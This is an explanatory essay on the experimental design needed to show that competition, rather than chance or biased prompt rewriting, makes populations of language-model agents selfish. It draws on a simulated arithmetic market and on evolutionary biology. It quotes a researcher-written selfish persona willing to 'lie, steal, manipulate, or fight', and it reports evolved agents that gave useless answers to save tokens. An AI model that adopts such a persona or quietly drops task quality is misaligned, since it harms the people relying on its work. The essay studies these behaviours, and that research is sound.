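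Cost explains many of these choices. One run of the donor game with 12 Claude agents cost $10.21, so most groups could not have afforded a version with 500 agents and hundreds of generations. Willis and colleagues instead asked each model for its strategies once, collected 9,216 in total, and used ordinary code to play the games. Each kind of analysis then took a few hours to compute. The strategies can react to events within a game but cannot learn between games, which also removes memory as a rival explanation. However, this method leaves out live agents, which read messages, change their minds and occasionally do something nobody would have written down in advance.

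Each run gives only one history, so extra computing time is often better used on more runs than on longer ones, as long as each run already covers enough turnovers for the effects of selection to show.

### Who wrote the selfish variants

Several of these societies contained selfishness because the researchers put it there. Willis and colleagues asked a model for strategies that were individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish, and told it to align clearly with that mindset. The selfish type in the hunter-gatherer band comes from a prompt by Zhou and colleagues that describes an agent "willing to lie, steal, manipulate, or fight if necessary". *TerraLingua* uses personality scales with aggressive and calculating ends, which its designers chose.

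A test of whether selfish assistants would out-compete considerate ones has to start with both. But selection then gives a distribution explanation, not an origin explanation, of why 89% of users in the large public goods groups ended up with a Selfish assistant.

In the donor game, by contrast, nobody wrote a stingy strategy. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open by giving away 20%, and one in the tenth generation had a new plan to open with 6%. It is uncertain whether selection contributed to that plan, since GPT-4o rewrote the strategies and may tend to make them stingier.

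To test whether competition can *originate* selfishness, a researcher could give every founder the same neutral prompt, one that mentions neither rivals nor survival. Each newcomer would get a rewritten copy of a single parent's prompt, and the number of copies would depend on the parent's earnings in a game with groups large enough that free-riding raises an agent's earnings. The researcher would record the founders' behaviour in a fixed set of situations as a baseline. If agents from the fiftieth generation took more in those situations than the greediest founder had, survivor sorting could not explain the increase, and the family tree would show whether the prompts at each step towards greed were copied more often than the ones they replaced.

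## Show that selection, and not chance or biased copying, made the change

Suppose a researcher has run that experiment, and agents from the fiftieth generation take more than the greediest founder did. Selection could be the reason, but *drift* and *mutation bias* also change what newcomers inherit. Drift is chance in which agents get copied. Mutation bias is a serious alternative explanation whenever a language model rewrites the prompts.

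Researchers need six findings to show that selection, rather than chance or biased copying, made agents more selfish. Descendants must behave more selfishly than their ancestors in the same conditions, offspring must resemble their parents, and more selfish agents must leave more copies. The change must also be larger than it is without selection, recur in independent runs, and stop or reverse when researchers remove the reward for selfishness or scramble inheritance.

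Biologists have known for over a century that an experiment can give the predicted result for a reason other than the one being tested. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* (Teotónio, Estes and colleagues, 2017) describes how Émile Maupas bred small worms by self-fertilisation to see whether the population would eventually die out. It did after nearly 50 generations, but only because a spike in temperature had damaged the worms' reproduction.

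### A market as the model case

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* comes closest to providing these findings, although it studies arithmetic. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer one question a round for 25 rounds. A typical question asks for the product of two five-digit numbers minus the product of two others. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

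In one market, a wrong answer also brings a fine of 500. The other has no fines but charges 1 unit per token of output. An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt. The simulator then picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random and has Claude rewrite its system prompt "with variation" for a new agent, which inherits nothing else. The agents never learn the payment rules, get no feedback and remember nothing between rounds, so neither memory nor imitation can explain a change.

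The payments show how strong selection is. An agent that risks fines breaks even when it gets 80% of answers right. The first agents got 37% right, so they lost about 215 units a round and could expect to go bankrupt within five rounds. In the other market, the first agents used 309 tokens per answer and lost about 209 units a round.

A third condition is a *neutral control*, with the same copying and variation but no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the simulator removes two random agents and replaces them with rewritten copies of random parents. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

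### Ancestors and descendants in a common garden

A *common-garden test* compares ancestors and descendants in the same fresh environment, with their memories cleared. The name comes from experiments that grow plants from different places side by side. Biologists can freeze ancestral worms and thaw them years later for the comparison. With agents, it is enough to save every prompt and the exact model that ran it.

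Biologists often raise the evolved animals in the common garden for a few generations before measuring them, to remove effects that parents pass on because of their own living conditions. *Experimentally induced intrasexual mating competition and sex‐specific evolution* gives a figure of two to four generations. An agent may likewise start with its parent's savings, notes or location. A researcher who knows everything of this kind that the simulator passes on can reset it all at once. Otherwise, running the agents for a generation or two under standard conditions is a sensible precaution.

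Founders and descendants should also face the same neighbours, either a panel of opponents frozen at the start or scripts that behave the same way every time. Otherwise a descendant may look greedier just because its neighbours provoke it more. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) measures progress against a frozen panel for a similar reason. Its prompts compete against others from the current population, and those scores cannot establish progress because the opponents may be improving too.

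According to the same work, sorting among the founders can raise a population's average without any new variant. Suppose the founders attack in 20% of common-garden trials on average, and their descendants, which all come from one founder that attacked in 35%, attack in 50%. Then 15 of the 30 percentage points came from sorting among the founders, and the other 15 came from changes along the lineage. Comparing each descendant with its own founder separates the two effects.

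The market already meets part of this test, because its agents have no memories and all answer the same question in a given round. But the question in round 25 may be easier or harder than the one in round 1, so a difference between those rounds could come from the questions. Comparing the three conditions in round 25 avoids this problem, because all three used the same sets of questions.

### Measuring heritability

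To find out whether selfishness is heritable, a researcher scores parents and offspring in the common garden and fits a straight line through the pairs, with the parent's score on the horizontal axis. If parents that differ by 20 points have offspring that differ by 10, the slope is 0.5. When each newcomer has one parent, the slope estimates the heritability, h². If each newcomer blended two parents, the slope against one parent's score would be only about half of h².

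Researchers who study HIV use the same method, treating the person who transmits the virus as the parent and the person infected as the offspring. The trait is the set-point viral load, the level at which the virus in the blood settles. Viral load affects who transmits, so donors are not a random sample of carriers. *High Heritability Is Compatible with the Broad Distribution* explains that the slope still equals the heritability, because donors are selected on the same trait that the researchers measure. For the same reason, the method works in a society where only the most selfish agents reproduce, though the narrow range of parents makes the slope less precise.

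The slope can overstate heritability. *Immuno-epidemiological Modeling of HIV-1 Predicts High Heritability of the Set-Point Virus Load* points out that this happens when what the recipient gets depends on the donor's own circumstances. It would happen if agents rewrote their notes after a famine and handed them to their offspring. It would also happen if offspring grew up in the same poor patch of land as their parents and the researcher used scores from the run instead of the common garden.

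The slope can also be too shallow, because a score based on a few trials is partly luck. Suppose that agents' true attack rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that the simulator copies prompts exactly. With ten trials per agent, the slope will be about 0.55 even though inheritance is perfect. With a hundred, it will be about 0.92.

Rewriting can also move offspring away from their parents in a consistent direction, which shifts the whole parent-offspring line up or down without necessarily changing its slope. *Inheritance as an Admission Test* studies operators that merge a donor agent's prompt into another agent's. It compares each merged child with a "zero-dose" child, which the same operator produces without the donor's contribution. Any difference between the two children is inherited from the donor, while anything they share could come from rewording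 alone. A researcher whose newcomers have one parent can run a similar control by having the model rewrite a bland, unrelated prompt.

The market researchers did not report a slope, but they have published all 1,751 prompts and the code, so others could calculate one.

### Counting copies

Teotónio and colleagues consider competition experiments the best way to measure selection. The experimenter mixes two recognisable types in known proportions and follows their shares. If one type's share goes from p₀ to p after G generations, its advantage is

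s = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))]/G

where s is the *selection coefficient*. In the earlier example with exact copying, in which selfish agents left three offspring each and the others one, the selfish share went from 0.50 to 0.75, 0.90 and 0.96. The gains shrink from 25 points to 15 and then 6, which could look as if selection were weakening. But s is ln 3, or about 1.10, in every generation, because selfish agents always leave three times as many offspring.

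An experiment with a small society cannot show selection for a small advantage. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, selection is ineffective when the population size multiplied by the selective advantage is below 1. In a society of 20, selection is therefore ineffective for any advantage below about 5%. A society of 500 could respond to an advantage of 0.2%, given enough time.

When the types are less distinct, the researcher can compare each agent's common-garden score with the number of copies it left, which gives the covariance in the Price equation. Agents still alive at the end have not finished reproducing, so the researcher should leave out those born late in the run.

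The most convincing test follows a particular change from its origin. Hintze did this with a population of 100 tiny models that copy themselves. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%, and two changes accounted for the rise. The ancestor made 2 exact copies among 24 offspring, a model with the first change made 12 among 21, and a model with both made 21 among 25. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both changes. In an agent society, the equivalent would be to find a line in a prompt that makes agents raid, compare how many offspring agents with the line and close relatives without it leave, and watch the line spread.

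### What changes with no selection at all

The markets had clear effects, but so did rewriting prompts with no market. This table gives the averages over ten runs, with p-values that the researchers adjusted for having carried out twelve tests:

| Measure and condition | Round 1 | Round 25 | Adjusted p, round 1 against round 25 | Adjusted p, against neutral in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, errors fined | 37% | 94% | 0.016 | 0.041 |
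| Accuracy, tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Accuracy, neutral | 38% | 67% | 0.117 | |
| Tokens per answer, errors fined | 312 | 443 | 0.016 | 0.212 |
| Tokens per answer, tokens charged | 309 | 160 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Tokens per answer, neutral | 310 | 383 | 0.129 | |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the market with fines, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral runs, where being right brought no advantage. Agents in the market with fines ended 27 points above those in the neutral runs, so selection may account for only about half of the rise. The before-and-after figures for the market with fines would not show this on their own.

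In the market that charged for tokens, the before-and-after figures instead understate the effect of selection. Accuracy fell by 27 points, but rewriting without selection tended to raise it, and the agents ended up 57 points below the neutral runs.

Under fines, agents went from 312 tokens per answer to 443, and the test statistic shows that the average rose in all ten runs. This rise alone does not show that fines selected for longer answers, because token use also rose in the neutral runs, to 383, which is more than half the increase. The remaining gap of 60 tokens has an adjusted p-value of 0.21, so chance could easily produce it. Selection may have contributed, since longer working helps with arithmetic, but ten runs per condition cannot establish that it did.

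Neither neutral rise is statistically significant, but ignoring them would be a mistake because it would treat 29 points as zero. The researchers avoid this by testing the markets directly against the neutral runs, and they say that they cannot rule out a mutation bias towards more elaborate answers. Such a bias would not be surprising, since a model asked to vary the instructions for an arithmetic service may well add something about taking care or showing working.

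Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied this kind of bias by itself. They had language models rewrite a short program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid rewrite, so there was no selection. The programs steered a simple agent around a grid. An ordinary random mutation procedure produced about 143 different program structures in 300 steps, while the typical language-model chain produced about 10 because the model kept returning to the same few forms.

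The bias depended on the model and on small differences in the wording of the instruction. In 30 chains with the instruction "Generate a program with a small mutation applied", the model used an average of 1.7 structures. When the instruction asked for "exploratory modifications", it used 140. Claude Sonnet 4 got stuck on as few as 6 different programs, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301. A neutral control therefore has to use the same model and rewriting instruction as the runs it checks.

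These experiments measured the form of programs, not behaviour, so they do not show that rewriting makes agents greedier. Gurkan and colleagues describe earlier work by Perez and colleagues, in which language models passed texts along a chain, as in the game of telephone, and properties such as toxicity and positivity settled towards a steady level. If selfishness in prompts behaves like toxicity, a lineage could become more or less selfish until it reached the level that the model's rewriting tends to produce. The donor-game study had no neutral control, so it cannot rule this out.

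Living things have copying biases too. Teotónio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers bred worms for larger and smaller bodies, where the tendency of mutations to make worms smaller could explain the apparent response to selection.

The control for the market with fines has one weakness, its faster turnover. The neutral runs replaced 2 agents a round, while the market replaced an average of 0.74. Under random copying, the final agents would be about 2.5 rewrites from their founders in the neutral runs and 0.9 in the market, so any bias had more than twice as many opportunities to have an effect in the neutral runs. If the 29-point rise built up evenly with each rewrite, a control with the market's turnover would have risen by only about 11 points, and selection would account for more of the 94%. The market that charged for tokens replaced almost exactly as many agents as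 the neutral runs, so its comparison is fair.

A *yoked* control separates the effect of selection from chance. The researcher records how many agents go bankrupt in each round of the market, then removes the same number of randomly chosen agents in the matching round of a paired neutral run.

### How far chance can move a small society

As calculated earlier, when half of 20 agents are selfish and copies of randomly chosen parents replace all 20, chance alone gives the selfish share a standard deviation of about 11.2 percentage points after one generation. About one such society in four will then have at least 13 or at most 7 selfish agents.

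For the mean of ten independent societies, the standard deviation is 11.2/√10, or about 3.5 points. A 10-point rise after one generation could therefore easily be chance in a single society, but would be surprising in the mean of ten.

Drift accumulates. After t generations of N agents, starting from a share p, the variance is

p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵗ]

| Generations | Standard deviation, one run of 20 agents | Standard deviation, mean of ten runs |
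|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 24 points | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 32 points | 10 points |
| 25 | 43 points | 13 points |

After 25 generations, a typical run has moved most of the way to having only selfish agents or none, so a run that ends with 20 selfish agents is not unusual.

The same reasoning gives a rough check on the 29-point rise in accuracy in the neutral runs. If accuracy were an all-or-nothing trait that agents copied perfectly, replacing two of the 20 agents at random in each of 25 rounds would give the mean of ten runs a standard deviation of about 7 points, so chance in who was copied is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mutation bias is a more likely cause, though easier questions in the last round might have contributed.

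Selection increases random change in every trait it does not act on. If only five of the 20 agents have offspring, and they succeed for reasons unrelated to selfishness, the selfish share of the next generation has a standard deviation of 22 points instead of 11. Teotónio and colleagues make the general point that stronger selection reduces the effective number of parents. A neutral control that picks parents at random therefore underestimates how far an irrelevant trait can drift in a competitive run.

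Lineages show this narrowing. The simulated market began each run with 20 founders, and by round 25 this is what remained on average:

| Condition | Founding lineages left | Share of agents from the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 6.7 | 32% |

The neutral runs lost two-thirds of their lineages with no selection, so losing most lineages is not evidence that the survivors were better. In the market that charged for tokens, one founder's descendants usually took over even though turnover was the same as in the neutral runs, which is evidence that the surviving lineage was better. The market with fines also kept fewer lineages than the neutral runs, even though it replaced far fewer agents, which would ordinarily preserve more lineages.

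When one founder's descendants take over, traits that did nothing to help them also spread. Experimenters could easily measure this effect by putting a harmless line, such as a favourite colour, in each founder's prompt. Such material can pick up errors, as it did in one lineage of Hintze's models, where 26 of 100 facts that made no difference to the lineage's success had errors after 300 steps. If the favourite colours in a society change as much as the agents' selfishness does, selfishness may have changed by chance as well.

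### Runs, not agents, are the units

Most agents in a run are relatives, so they are not independent observations. In the market that charged for tokens, nearly all were related. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore treats each run as one observation and uses the average of its agents. Ten runs with 20 agents each give ten observations rather than 200.

Ignoring this can cause large errors. Suppose ten societies of 20 agents start at 50% selfish, with no selection. A researcher who treats the final 200 agents as independent would calculate a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for the selfish share, and would report an effect if the share moved by more than 7 points. But after five generations the true standard deviation is 7.5 points, so the researcher would report an effect more than a third of the time instead of the intended 5%.

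Ten runs are also close to the minimum for some purposes. If only chance is at work, the probability that all ten runs change in the same direction is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.002. The researchers' before-and-after test, which ranks the changes in the ten runs, cannot give a lower p-value. With five runs, the lowest possible p-value is 2 in 32, or 0.06, which misses the usual 5% threshold however large the change. Neutral runs need as much replication as selected ones. In simulations by Teotónio and colleagues, it was much easier to detect that populations had changed from their ancestors than that they differed from a control, and detecting either reliably took a moderate to large number of populations.

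Getting the same result in repeated runs is evidence against drift, but not against bias. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied groups of GPT-4o agents that had to agree on a name for something, either "Dog" or "Cat", with no reward for either choice. Each agent saw what others had said and adjusted its own choice. In groups of 8, the winner varied from run to run. In groups of 800, a slight leaning was enough to make "Cat" win consistently. Tanaka calls the second pattern selection, meaning any systematic advantage for one outcome, but here the advantage came from the agents' own tendency, not from a payoff. A tendency of the model could likewise make every run of a large society end up selfish, so repetition cannot replace the neutral control.

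The starting point of the runs also matters. Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection*, separated three influences on antibiotic resistance in a species of bacteria. They began with six strains with different pasts and grew three populations from each in rising doses of a new drug. They measured selection by the shift in average resistance across all populations, chance by the spread among populations from the same strain, and history by the differences between strains. After three days at a low dose, history explained 62% of the variation in resistance and selection 31%. By the twelfth day, at a much higher dose, selection explained 48% and history 31%.

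An experiment on an agent society could use the same layout, with several founding prompts and several runs from each. Results that hold for only one founding prompt would count as an effect of history. Each founding prompt would also need a neutral control, because biased rewriting would shift the average too and look like selection.

### Removing the reward or scrambling inheritance

If selection made the agents selfish, removing it should change their behavior only gradually. Suppose the researcher changes the payoffs in an evolved society so that selfish agents no longer earn more. The agents should still act selfishly at first, because they have the same prompts. Over later generations, the trait should drift or move wherever the rewriting of prompts pushes it. An immediate change in the same agents would instead point to a reaction to the new conditions, as when agents become less selfish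 once food returns after a shortage.

Reversing the reward is a stronger test. Biologists use the term reverse evolution for returning an evolved population to its ancestors' conditions. If selfish agents leave fewer copies, selfishness should decline over the generations, as long as some variation remains. A society descended from one founder may have little variation, and selfishness would then not decline until rewriting produced unselfish prompts again.

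Scrambling inheritance leaves the rewards in place but breaks the link between an agent's success and the prompts newcomers receive. The researcher should draw every newcomer's prompt from a fixed stock of founders' prompts. Deaths can still raise average selfishness among older agents, but newcomers should stop becoming more selfish from one generation to the next. Copying the prompts of randomly chosen survivors would not break the link, because the survivors are already a selected group. If 80% of selfish agents and 40% of the others survive each round, the selfish share would still rise from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89 over three rounds, with selection at full strength.

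The market researchers did not run a reversal, but their two markets started from the same initial prompt and moved accuracy in opposite directions, to 94% and 10%. No single bias in the rewriting could do that. In a reversal, agents that get 10% of answers right would lose about 350 units a round in the market with fines. Most would be bankrupt by the third round, and the simulator might have almost no survivors to copy. A smaller fine would give better variants time to appear.

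### When the trait that pays is a different one

The second market charged only for tokens and neither rewarded nor punished accuracy, but accuracy still collapsed. Biologists call traits *correlated* when they tend to change together because they share a cause, as tameness and floppy ears did in Belyaev's foxes. Here the shared cause is that language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps. The correlation between accuracy and tokens per answer was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral runs, so it came from how the model works, not from selection.

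The inherited prompts show how this happened. Late prompts in that market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Late prompts in the market with fines include "Double-check your calculations". No agent planned to save money by being careless, because none knew that tokens cost money.

A society could become selfish in the same way. Suppose messages use energy and agents need them to arrange sharing. Terse agents would leave more copies, and sharing would decline even if selfish agents gained nothing by being selfish. Selection would have caused the change, but it would be wrong to say that competition rewarded selfishness. The neutral runs help here too, because they show which traits go together before any selection. A researcher can then vary how much energy messages use and see whether sharing changes with it.

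It is doubtful that the silent calculators count as selfish. The researchers write that agents with low costs and useless answers resemble the selfish systems that Hendrycks describes. An agent earns its 100 units even for a wrong answer, but nobody in the simulation loses anything by it, because no customer needed the right number and agents do not trade, talk or take from each other. They compete only through the rule that replaces bankrupt agents.

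The experiment also used only one model, both to answer the questions and to rewrite the prompts. Another model might have a different bias in rewriting or a weaker link between length and accuracy. The researchers used a pilot to tune the rewriting instruction, the number of agents and the number of rounds, so the result shows that selection can work this way under suitable settings, but not how often it would in a society that nobody had tuned. The markets differ in both fines and token charges, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either.

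### What each observation is worth

| Observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The society is more selfish at the end than at the start | Something changed | Scarcity, memory, deaths, drift, mutation bias or selection |
| Descendants are more selfish than their own founders in a common garden | What agents inherit has changed | Whether selection, drift or biased rewriting changed it |
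| The slope of offspring on parents is well above zero in a common garden | Selfishness is heritable | Whether it affects who gets copied |
| More selfish agents leave more copies | Selection acted on selfishness or on something linked to it | Whether selfishness was what paid, and whether the next generation changed |
| One founder's descendants take over, and this rarely happens in neutral runs | Some founders had an advantage | Which of their traits gave it to them |
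| The change is greater than in neutral runs with the same turnover | Selection contributed to the change | Whether it acted on selfishness or on a correlated trait |
| All ten independent runs change in the same direction | Drift is an unlikely explanation | Mutation bias or a shared reaction to the setting |
| Newcomers stop changing when inheritance is scrambled | The change depended on who the parents were | Which trait made parents successful |
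| Selfishness declines over generations when the reward is reversed | The reward was driving the change | Whether other models and other payoffs would give the same result |
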